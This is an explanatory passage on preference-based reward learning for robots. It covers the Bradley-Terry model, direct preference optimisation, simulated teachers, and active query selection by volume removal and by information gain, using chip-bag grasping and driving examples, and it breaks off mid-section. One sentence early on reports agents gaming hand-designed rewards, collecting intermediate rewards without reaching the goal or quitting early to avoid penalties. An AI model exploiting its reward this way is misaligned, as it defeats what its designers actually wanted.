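# Aligning robot policies with little human feedback: active preference queries and learned reward shaping

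## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by having that person compare behaviours. The person watches the robot do something in two ways and picks the better one, and a learning algorithm uses these choices to change how the robot acts. The approach is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is best known for training chatbots. It has had less effect on robots, mainly because comparisons of robot behaviour are harder to collect, so much research tries to reduce the number needed.

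*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. A robot arm has learned to pick up a bag of chips by imitating a varied group of human operators. Its owner wants the chips to stay whole, so the arm should hold the packaging by the edges, but it often squeezes the bag in the middle. Both grasps count as successes by the usual measure, since the bag leaves the table either way.

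The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations, here camera images, into actions. One run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*. A *reward* is a number that scores one step of behaviour, and the sum of the rewards over a trajectory or segment is its *return*. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error until it earns high returns, so anyone who could write down the right reward for gripping chip bags could leave much of the rest to the algorithm.

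It is hard to write a reward function for picking up a bag of chips. A reward of 1 for a lifted bag and 0 otherwise gives the same score to a grip that crushes the chips and one that holds the bag by its edge. A penalty on grip force protects the chips, but it also favours an arm that never touches the bag. A term for the distance between the fingers and the edge requires software that can find the edge of a crumpled bag in a camera image, and a designer must decide how many centimetres of misplacement are as bad as one dropped bag. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that success is often hard to define or measure, and that a reward that rarely arrives is a poor basis for learning. The extra terms that designers add to help learning tend to reward things that merely accompany success, and learning algorithms then exploit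 them. The survey reports agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

Demonstrations are an alternative to comparisons, but the chip-bag arm learned the wrong grip despite having them. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations generally fit more than one reward, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) cites a driving study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did. Arms with many joints are also hard to operate by hand. Choosing between two finished attempts is much easier for the owner, who only has to recognise a good grip.

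### From answers to a reward model

A *comparison* is a question that shows two behaviours and asks which is better. Whoever answers it is the *teacher*. To learn from the answers, an algorithm needs some assumption about how they come about, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*: the odds of preferring one behaviour grow exponentially with its advantage in return. For two segments A and B with returns $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that the teacher prefers A is

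$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Suppose the edge grip has a return of 2 and the middle squeeze a return of 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the teacher prefers the edge grip. A lead of 3 would give 95%, and equal returns give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, however many the robot collects.

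The model assumes that people answer inconsistently when two options are close and nearly always choose the better one when the difference is clear. People also make mistakes on easy questions, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes a 10% chance of a random answer, whatever the returns. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes the Thurstonian model alongside Bradley-Terry. The Thurstonian model adds Gaussian noise to each option's score and assumes that the teacher picks the option with the higher result.

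A more basic objection is that people may not compare segments by their return, or summed reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) cites evidence that human choices more closely follow regret, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best available ones. For example, if the reward depends on closeness to the bag, a segment in which the gripper starts next to the bag and fumbles has a higher return than one in which it starts far away and heads straight for the edge, yet a person may well prefer the direct approach. Most methods assume that people compare returns, so they would wrongly infer from this sensible answer that the direct approach has the higher return.

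A *reward model* is a function, fitted to the teacher's answers, that predicts the reward of a behaviour. It may be a weighted sum of a few measured quantities or a neural network that takes in states or images. Fitting it means adjusting its parameters until the probabilities that follow from its predicted returns agree with the answers. Let $\hat P$ be the predicted probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the teacher preferred A and 0 if the teacher preferred B. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

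$$L = -\,y\,\log \hat P(A \succ B) \;-\; (1-y)\,\log \hat P(B \succ A)$$

and the algorithm minimises the total over all comparisons. A reward model that predicts 73% for the edge grip incurs a loss of 0.31 if the teacher does pick the edge grip, and 1.31 if the teacher picks the squeeze. The correction to the predicted gap in returns is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other answer, 0.27 in the expected case and 0.73 in the surprising one. A surprise therefore moves the model almost three times as hard, including when the surprise is a slip of the finger. Ties can enter as $y = 0.5$, and pairs that the teacher cannot compare drop out of the data.

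### Two routes to a changed policy

To act, a robot needs a policy as well as a reward model. The older method trains the policy on the reward model by reinforcement learning, in a loop that *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) outlines clearly. The current policy acts and produces trajectories. A selection rule picks pairs of segments from these trajectories and sends the pairs to the teacher. The algorithm adds the new answers to the old ones, refits the reward model, and trains the policy on it. The cycle repeats until performance levels off or the *feedback budget* (the number of answers or the amount of human time that the method may use) runs out. This alternation between fitting a reward model and training a policy on it is called *preference-based reinforcement learning*.

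Policy training alternates with rounds of questions because the policy, as it improves, reaches situations that no earlier comparison covered, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. For example, the arm may learn to dangle the bag from one corner because the model predicts a high return for doing so, and it takes another round of questions to find out that the owner dislikes it. A smaller question budget means fewer rounds or fewer questions in each.

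Early rounds also provide less information than later ones. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that an untrained policy acts at random and shows little coherent behaviour, so the teacher's choice between two samples of it conveys little. Each refit also changes the reward, so the scores on earlier experience become outdated unless the algorithm recomputes them.

Reinforcement learning takes a great many trials, which is tolerable in a simulator and slow on a real arm. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without it, for language models in the first instance. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) starts from the objective that RLHF normally pursues: earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before any feedback. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price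 of straying. In a robot's terms, where $o$ is an observation and $a$ a sequence of actions that follows it, the best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(o,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each action sequence keeps its old probability, scaled up or down according to its reward $r$, and $Z(o)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

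$$r(o,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)} + \beta \log Z(o)$$

$Z(o)$ is expensive to compute, but it is the same for any two action sequences that start from the same observation. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, $Z(o)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid o)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid o)}\right)$$

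Here $a^+$ is the preferred action sequence, $a^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If training has doubled the probability of the edge grip and halved that of the squeeze, then with $\beta = 1$ the new policy implies an 80% chance that the teacher prefers the edge grip. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same shift implies only a 53% chance, so the loss stays high and the policy has to change more to fit the same answer. Each update raises the probability of the preferred behaviour and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a language model to degenerate.

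Tian and colleagues recommend DPO where no simulator is available or where real-world trials cost too much. Both conditions apply to handling a bag of chips, because soft objects are hard to simulate and a robot arm would crush many bags while learning. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) likewise attributes RLHF's poor scaling in robotics to its reliance on a reward model and reinforcement learning. But Tian and colleagues find that DPO still needs a significant number of pairs with a known preference, so it saves robot time but not human time. DPO also gives up a way to check reliability. Kaufmann and colleagues list as a benefit of a separate reward model that researchers can evaluate it in isolation, before or after a policy trains on it, whereas under DPO the reward exists only as a ratio between the probabilities of two policies.

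### What an answer costs and what it is worth

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note that a comparison between two behaviours yields at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes were equally likely beforehand. Twenty answers can thus tell apart at most 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, candidate rewards. A reward with ten weights, each limited to ten possible values, has ten billion versions, so singling out one of them would take at least 34 perfect answers. Real answers carry less than a full bit. If the algorithm can already predict with 73% confidence that the teacher will pick the edge grip, the answer carries 0.84 bits, and part of that reflects the teacher's inconsistency rather than the reward. Choosing the questions well, called *active query selection*, can bring each answer closer to the one-bit limit.

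Estimates of how many answers it takes to train a neural-network reward differ widely. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues say tens of thousands are typical. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, put the number at over 5,500 per policy for learning Atari video games.

People can compare clips of video games and simulated robots quickly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer. A physical robot has to carry out each behaviour before anyone can watch it, and then someone has to reset the scene. Tian and colleagues, who built a system for learning from very few rankings, report that collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day, or roughly two and a half minutes per ranking, assuming an eight-hour day. At that pace, collecting 5,500 answers for one task would take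 more than five working weeks.

### Simulated teachers

Because of this cost, most researchers replace people with a *simulated teacher*, a program that answers comparisons using a known reward. The simplest version, often called an oracle, adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Zhu and colleagues observe that most preference research in robotics works this way, apart from some qualitative demonstrations, and attribute this to cost. Lee and colleagues add that a program answers instantly, which lets researchers compare many algorithms over many runs. Researchers also know the simulated teacher's true reward, which they can't know for a person, so they can measure exactly how much of it the trained robot earns. Most published savings in human feedback are therefore reductions in the number of answers needed from a program, not from people.

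Wu and colleagues call this unrealistic, and they have a point. The methods are meant for tasks where nobody can supply a reward, but the simulated teacher in these tests uses a reward that somebody was able to write down. Success in the tests is therefore weak evidence about wishes like the chip owner's.

An oracle also makes no mistakes. To test how much this matters, Lee and colleagues built simulated teachers with one human failing each. One chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A short-sighted one gives most weight to the end of a segment, so an event ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last step. Another skips pairs in which neither segment shows much of the desired behaviour, and the last declares near-equal segments a tie. They tested two leading algorithms on two simulated walking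 tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly when some were wrong. Teachers that could skip pairs or declare ties did not hurt performance, and on a hard four-legged walking task they were more useful than the oracle, which always had to choose.

Perfectly consistent answers can also make true preferences harder to learn, according to work cited by Zhu and colleagues. One possible reason, under the Bradley-Terry model, is that how often a teacher wavers between two behaviours indicates how far apart their returns are. An oracle picks the edge grip every time, whether its return is higher by 0.01 or by 10, so its answers show which grip is better but not by how much.

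Fewer papers directly compare scripted teachers with people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for one method on seven datasets with both. Four people without a robotics background provided the human answers for the manipulation tasks, and those for the walking and hopping tasks came from an earlier collection. The average score fell only from 78.6 with the scripted teacher to 75.5 with people. Five of the seven scores moved by less than four points, but one of the two walking datasets dropped from 108.1 to 90.8, and nothing in the scripted results would have singled it out.

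### Reading a feedback count

A claim such as "learned from 400 answers" means little unless we also know how many answers the method used in total, who gave them, and what other supervision it relied on. Other supervision includes demonstrations, hand-written measurements from which the reward is built, and models trained beforehand on other data. It affects reliability as much as how much work the method takes, because it determines the parts of the reward that the answers don't. A teacher who sees only a handful of pairs has little chance of noticing if those parts are wrong.

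*Residual Reward Models* (2025) tests its method on the task of opening a window in simulation, using 400 answers from five human volunteers. They gave 20 answers every 10,000 steps over the first 200,000 steps of training. The interface displayed each segment's cumulative reward above the clip as a "soft reference", which may have drawn the volunteers' choices towards those of an oracle. The method also started from a rough reward supplied in advance. It learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for preference-based reinforcement learning, which struggled with so few answers. The comparison does not show how much of that lead came from better use of the answers and how much came from the initial reward.

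## Choosing each question: driving and robot-arm studies with hand-written features

In some of the robotics studies that used the least feedback, the designers settled most of the reward beforehand. They wrote down a few quantities that a teacher might care about and used comparisons only to learn how much each one matters. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) did this for a simulated self-driving car. Its algorithm generated each comparison to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible with every answer. Overlapping groups of researchers later extended the method to a robot arm, a ball-tossing robot and a lunar lander, and found a flaw in the original rule for choosing questions.

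Researchers call the measured quantities *features*. In the driving task that Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe, the features are the car's distance to the closest lane, its speed, its heading angle and its distance to the other vehicle. The return of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features $\Phi(\xi)$:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

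The weights $w$ are the only unknown. For two trajectories A and B, let $\psi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$ be the difference in their features. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\psi}}$$

where $P(A \mid w)$ is the probability that a teacher with weights $w$ prefers A. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking of trajectories unchanged, so these studies consider only weight vectors of length 1 or less. The length still affects the predicted noise, because larger weights imply steadier answers. The limit therefore also caps how consistent the model can expect a teacher to be.

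With four hand-written features, only four weights are left to learn. If each weight could take ten values, 14 perfect answers would be enough to single out one reward, compared with 34 for ten weights.

### A belief over the weights

The algorithm keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution $b(w)$ over the possible weights. It usually starts out uniform. After the teacher gives an answer $q$, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that a teacher with those weights would have given that answer:

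$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(q \mid w)\, b(w)$$

Suppose drive A is one unit faster than drive B but passes the other car two units closer. A cautious teacher has a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.9 on clearance, so A's return minus B's is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5, and the teacher picks A 18% of the time. A hurried teacher has these weights swapped and picks A 57% of the time. If the algorithm starts with even odds on the two teachers and the answer is B, the probability that the teacher is cautious rises to 66%, so the algorithm usually needs more answers to tell which teacher it has.

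The real belief covers infinitely many weight vectors, and no simple formula describes it after a few answers, so the algorithm samples from it with the Metropolis method. At each step, it proposes a small random change to the current weight vector. It accepts the change if the new vector is more probable under the belief. Otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the ratio of the new vector's probability to the current one's. After many steps, more probable vectors appear more often in the sample, so an average over the sample approximates an average over the belief. Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000 vectors for each update. To speed up the sampling, they replaced the Bradley-Terry curve with a simpler one that leaves a vector's probability unchanged if the vector agrees with the answer and shrinks it exponentially if the vector disagrees.

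The algorithm then has to find a good comparison. A driving question consists of a starting state, the movements of the other cars, and two sequences of controls for the robot's own car. An optimiser can search over these directly, subject to the physics of the simulator. Alternatively, the algorithm can generate a large set of random pairs, compute their features once, and search them for each new question; several of these studies used 500,000 pairs. Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable, so with either method the algorithm chooses only the next question that looks best.

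### Volume removal and its flaw

Sadigh and colleagues scored a question by *volume removal*. Suppose the teacher answers A. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief at each $w$ by $P(A \mid w)$, and before the algorithm rescales the result to sum to one, its total has shrunk from 1 to

$$\bar P(A) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\left[P(A \mid w)\right]$$

which is the average probability of the answer A under the current belief. The missing part, $1-\bar P(A)$, is the volume that the answer removes. The algorithm does not know the answer in advance, so in Bıyık and Sadigh's version it picks the question with the best worst case:

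$$\max_{A,\,B}\ \min\left\{1-\bar P(A),\; 1-\bar P(B)\right\}$$

The score is at most 0.5, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. Similarly, a good question in a guessing game splits the remaining possibilities in half.

But two answers can be equally likely for different reasons. Half of the candidate weights may strongly favour A and the other half B, in which case the answer is valuable, or every candidate may give each answer a 50% chance. Two identical trajectories are always in the second case, so they get the highest possible score. Yet the answer leaves the belief unchanged, because it removes half of the volume at every point and rescaling then restores it.

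Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved this for a question with any number of options. With $K$ options, the expected volume removed is one minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Those squares add up to at least $1/K$, so the score is at most $1-1/K$, and $K$ identical trajectories reach that limit. Volume removal had still worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser seldom finding the best-scoring question. The score has many local peaks, and the optimiser stops at one of them, often at an informative question.

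Even without identical pairs, the rule leads to hard questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Cutting the range in half means asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and nobody can tell these apart by watching.

### Information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues replaced volume removal with *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights once the teacher has answered. They measure uncertainty by entropy $H$, in bits:

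$$\text{IG} = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\left[H(w \mid q)\right]$$

Computing the entropy of the weights directly would be awkward. By Bayes' rule, however, an answer changes the probability of a weight vector by the factor $P(q \mid w)/\bar P(q)$, so the gain can also be written in terms of the answers:

$$\text{IG} = \mathbb{E}_{w}\sum_q P(q \mid w)\,\log_2\frac{P(q \mid w)}{\bar P(q)} = H(\bar P) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H\big(P(\cdot \mid w)\big)\right]$$

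The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the algorithm's prediction of the teacher's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the teacher's weights were known, and it is large when the teacher finds the options hard to tell apart. A good question has an answer that the algorithm cannot predict but the teacher can give with confidence. Both terms are averages over the sampled weights, so the calculation takes about as much computation as volume removal.

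For example, the algorithm considers its teacher equally likely to be cautious or hurried, and it can ask about three pairs of drives. In the first pair, the drives are identical. In the second, the car either hangs back or cuts in sharply. In the third, it either hangs back or overtakes at a moderate speed.

| Pair of drives | Cautious teacher picks the first drive | Hurried teacher picks the first drive | Volume score | Information gain |
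|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Hang back or cut in | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Hang back or overtake moderately | 90% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.40 bits |

For the cutting-in pair, the uncertainty about the answer is one bit. Knowing which teacher is answering would leave 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The entropy of the belief falls by the same amount, because either answer moves it from 50/50 (one bit) to 90/10 (0.47 bits). For the identical pair, the uncertainty about the answer is one bit even when the teacher is known, so the gain is zero.

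Volume removal gives the identical pair, which is useless as a question, the same score as the cutting-in pair. It ranks the identical pair above the moderate overtake, even though the algorithm would learn a good deal from the answer about the overtake. The overtake scores lower because its two answers are not quite equally likely (55% and 45%). Using the expected volume instead of the worst case gives it a score of 0.495, still below the identical pair's.

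Letting the teacher reply "about equal" partly fixes the problem. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues model this reply with a threshold $\delta$ below which the teacher cannot perceive a difference. They set $\delta = 1$, which gives an identical pair a 46% chance of "about equal" and a 27% chance of each other answer. Because the three replies are not equally likely, the identical pair no longer has the top volume score. In their simulations, the extra reply helped volume removal considerably, but information gain still learned faster.

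Neither rule comes with a useful guarantee. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions their method needs. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) points out that this bound concerns volume in the belief before rescaling, so it is a poor measure of how well the robot learns. *Asking Easy Questions* had claimed a similar bound for information gain, but the 2020 paper acknowledges that information gain lacks the mathematical property such a bound requires when each question depends on earlier answers.

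Information gain provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for example for the time it takes to answer, and the algorithm stops once no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. The rule works because additional questions have diminishing returns, so if no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions is either. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the teacher's time. *Asking Easy Questions* set this exchange rate using 100 simulated teachers whose true weights were known, and tested it on 100 others. The rule also measures only the uncertainty within the model, so if the model omits something the teacher cares about, the algorithm can assign high probability to the wrong weights and stop.

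### Simulated answers and real people

In simulation, these studies measure success by *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Sadigh and colleagues found that their method converged faster in the driving task than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not compose them. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues then compared information gain with volume removal on driving, tossing, reaching with a Fetch robot arm, and an abstract test system. Using 100 random sets of true weights, they found that information gain reached a higher alignment than volume removal for the same number of answers on all four tasks.

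The simulated teachers also gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain questions than to the volume-removal ones, especially early on. Their error rate was only slightly lower than on random questions, probably because two random drives often differ enough to be easy to compare. Information gain improves on random selection more by avoiding questions that would add little to the earlier answers.

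These simulations are close to a best case because they meet two conditions that real teachers don't. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features given to the algorithm, and the simulated teacher's mistakes followed the same formula the algorithm used to interpret them.

*Asking Easy Questions* therefore includes a user study. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and tossing, and 12 people watched a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each selection rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, significantly more than information gain did for driving and tossing. After those two tasks,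 participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The Fetch participants did not make this comparison because planning for the arm would have taken too much computing time.

So information gain beats volume removal with real people after only 15 answers. But to encourage consistent answers, the researchers first had each participant rank the features, which were described in plain language. This primed people to judge the robot by the same few quantities the reward model uses, and probably made their answers more consistent than those of someone who simply watches a robot and reacts. The study also did not include randomly chosen questions for comparison, so it does not show how much active selection helps with human teachers.

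### Starting from a demonstration

Since an answer carries at most one bit, it makes sense to begin with something richer. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had the teacher first show the robot what to do, and only then answer questions. They called the method DemPref, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues later extended it, chiefly with information gain and the rule for when to stop. DemPref sets the starting belief from the demonstrations $\xi^D$:

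$$b_0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, w \cdot \sum_{\xi^D} \Phi(\xi^D)\Big)\, P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the belief before any demonstration, and $\beta$ sets how much to trust the demonstrations. Weights under which the demonstrations earn a high return become more likely. The default $\beta$ of 0.02 is low. If one weight vector gives a demonstration a return ten points higher than another does, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of only 1.22. The formula also ignores how much better other trajectories would have scored under the same weights, so it is a rough starting point.

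With simulated teachers, one demonstration and 10 answers gave DemPref an alignment that took 30 answers without a demonstration in the driving task, 35 in the lunar lander and 20 with the simulated Fetch arm. Three demonstrations worked better than one on the lander, but in driving the extra demonstrations helped only during the first ten answers. On the Fetch arm, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and several poor ones concentrate the belief about the reward on the wrong values. Questions can correct that belief, but doing so uses up some of the limited number available.

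Bıyık, Losey and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before the questions. A demonstration that the teacher gives unprompted provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the algorithm can choose more informative questions if it has already seen one. The argument is sound for a single question, but their proof for a series assumes that choosing the best question at each step also produces the best series, which is not guaranteed.

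The researchers tested DemPref with 15 people and a physical Fetch robot, whose arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained the robot once with five demonstrations, from which a standard method inferred a reward, and once with one demonstration followed by 15 questions chosen by volume removal. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation, then ran it on the real arm in a different layout. Participants rated the robot trained with questions as better at the task and said they would rather use that system again (both p < 0.05).

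When the demonstration-only robot failed, it often did not even try to reach the goal. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, which made no visible difference in the training layout. In one test layout the block stood closer to the robot, and the penalty for going near it outweighed the benefit of reaching the goal. This problem was much milder with the reward learned with questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues suggest that comparisons may work better than demonstrations when features are poorly designed and the range of training situations is narrow, but they did not test this rigorously.

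Participants did not find DemPref easier to use than giving demonstrations, although many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. Several complained about the wait, since computing each question took about 45 seconds. That adds up to more than 11 minutes over 15 questions, which a count of answers does not include.

### Asking in batches

Two years earlier, Bıyık and Sadigh had reduced the waiting time by computing several questions at once. Their algorithm updates its belief only after the teacher has answered the whole batch, so the slow sampling and search run once per batch. With batches of ten, the average computing time per question fell from 79.2 seconds to 5.5 for driving and from 177.4 seconds to 4.1 for the lunar lander. For a session of 150 driving questions, that cuts total computing time from 3.3 hours to about 14 minutes. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison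 somewhat favours batching, because the batch methods searched a set of pairs prepared in advance, whereas the single-question method ran a full optimisation each time.

Batching requires more answers, because no answer can influence the other questions in its batch. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs wastes much of the teacher's effort, because those pairs tend to resemble one another. If a batch contains the cutting-in pair from the table twice, the first copy yields 0.53 bits and the second only 0.21. Even 0.21 bits requires the teacher's second answer to be independent of the first, and a person who sees the same pair again will probably repeat the same choice, right or wrong.

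The remedy is to make the questions in a batch differ. Bıyık and Sadigh first shortlist the 200 highest-scoring pairs and describe each one by its difference in features, $\psi$. One of their methods sorts the shortlist into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each. Another does the same using only pairs on the outer edge of the shortlist, which lie further apart. The method that worked best, *successive elimination*, repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the less informative one until ten pairs remain.

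On the abstract test system, with a simulated teacher that made mistakes, successive elimination needed more answers than choosing each question separately but fewer than asking random questions. Taking the ten best-scoring pairs was significantly worse than the methods that spread the questions out. On the lunar lander and the tossing robot, the single-question method did poorly, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to its optimiser getting stuck. In theory, a batch of ten might need ten times as many answers in the worst case, since the proof counts only the best question in each batch. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches, because early answers are the most informative. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also uses batches but scores the questions by information gain, citing the failures of volume removal.

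Ten people tried the 2018 method, answering 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in a scenario with a fixed speed, where the learned reward controlled only the steering. The tossing task took about 100. The researchers themselves judged when the behaviour looked right, and they did not compare the method with any other way of selecting questions. Both numbers are much higher than the 15 answers per method in *Asking Easy Questions*, but that study asked only which of two learned rewards people liked better, and people can prefer a reward long before it is good enough to use.

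### Learning only what changes the behaviour

Alignment and information gain both give credit for learning any difference between weight vectors, but many different weight vectors can produce the same driving, and the person in the car notices only how it drives.

Suppose three weight vectors are still equally likely. Under the first two, the car stays behind a slow lorry, and under the third it overtakes. Question A would separate the first vector from the other two, and question B would separate the third from the first two. If the teacher answers without error, each question yields 0.92 bits about the weights, so the two score equally on information gain. But question B settles whether the car should overtake, while question A removes only 0.25 of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty about that.

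The *generalised acquisition function*, a 2024 criterion for selecting questions, uses this difference. The designer defines when two rewards count as equivalent, for example when they rank behaviours in the same order, and the criterion selects questions only to tell apart rewards that are not equivalent. This avoids questions about distinctions that never affect the robot's behaviour, so people should need to answer fewer questions.

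The saving depends on knowing where the robot will operate. The Fetch arm that failed to reach for its goal had learned a faulty reward, but the fault did not show in the training layout. A criterion based only on behaviour in that layout would not have prompted a question about the weight on the block. The designer therefore has to define equivalence over the situations the robot will meet later, including ones where the remaining candidate rewards would disagree.

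### Pairs that people cannot judge

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people always answer more reliably when the gap in return between two behaviours is larger. But people can also struggle to compare behaviours that have too little in common. In the tossing study, some participants did not know how to compare two throws when one of them landed between the two baskets, and the learned weights for this group remained much more uncertain.

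*Active query synthesis for preference learning*, by Nadagouda and Davenport, uses a response model in which answers can have different levels of confidence. It computes the most informative pair directly in a continuous space, because searching a list of pairs is slow and limits accuracy to what the list contains. Info-Synth, the 2026 framework that developed from this work, models answers as unreliable both when two options are nearly identical and when they are entirely dissimilar. This makes the second term of the information gain large at both extremes, so the algorithm favours pairs that differ clearly but remain comparable. When it can only use existing pairs, it selects ones close to the ideal pair it has computed.

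This is a sensible correction, especially for methods that would otherwise choose extreme contrasts to get a confident answer. The evidence from robotics is still limited, since Info-Synth's robotics test consisted of tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot. Searching a continuous space also has risks, as when the optimiser got stuck on the lunar lander.

### What the features leave out

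These methods all depend on someone having listed the right features. If a passenger dislikes hard braking but the list contains only lane position, speed, heading and clearance, no setting of the weights can express that dislike. If the faster drives also tend to brake harder, the passenger will keep choosing the slower ones, and the algorithm will learn a penalty on speed. The car will then drive slowly even on an empty road where it has no need to brake. The probability distribution over the weights may be very narrow by this point, because the passenger's answers were consistent.

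Active selection makes the omission harder to discover. If two drives match on all four features but differ in braking, then $\psi = 0$ and the model predicts that the teacher is equally likely to choose either one, whatever the weights. The model therefore assigns the question zero information gain, and the algorithm will never choose it, even though it would isolate the problem. Random questions would occasionally include pairs with similar features, where a teacher's firm and repeated preference would be a sign that something was missing.

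Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study contains a mild case of this. One of the ten participants preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another saw some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The feature for distance to the other vehicle did not mark where a near miss became a crash. The learned weights were more uncertain for these two people than for the others. That uncertainty is a useful warning, but it is not enough to tell whether a person was inconsistent, had unusual tastes, or was judging something the features did not capture.

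Even with a complete list of features, a weighted sum cannot represent a passenger who likes 50 kilometres per hour and dislikes both 30 and 70, because the reward can only rise or only fall as speed increases. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can fit curved relationships and estimates its own uncertainty. The reward can then peak at a moderate speed, and the algorithm can still choose questions by information gain. But people still choose the features that describe each trajectory, so the model cannot learn that a passenger minds the braking if no feature captures it. Neural networks can learn a reward without such a list, but choosing questions for them is harder, and the small feedback counts in these studies do not carry over.

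## Directing questions at what demonstrations left unclear

Demonstrations can reduce the number of questions a robot has to ask, but misleading ones increase it, because the first answers only correct a wrong starting belief. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their robot identifies which features the demonstrations conveyed poorly, discards what it inferred about them, and learns about them again from comparisons. The reward is still a weighted sum of hand-written features, as in the driving studies.

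In one example, a teacher guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a table. The teacher steers around a laptop but pays little attention to how close the arm passes to someone nearby, so that distance varies between demonstrations. The robot cannot tell whether the teacher is indifferent to the distance or had too much else to control.

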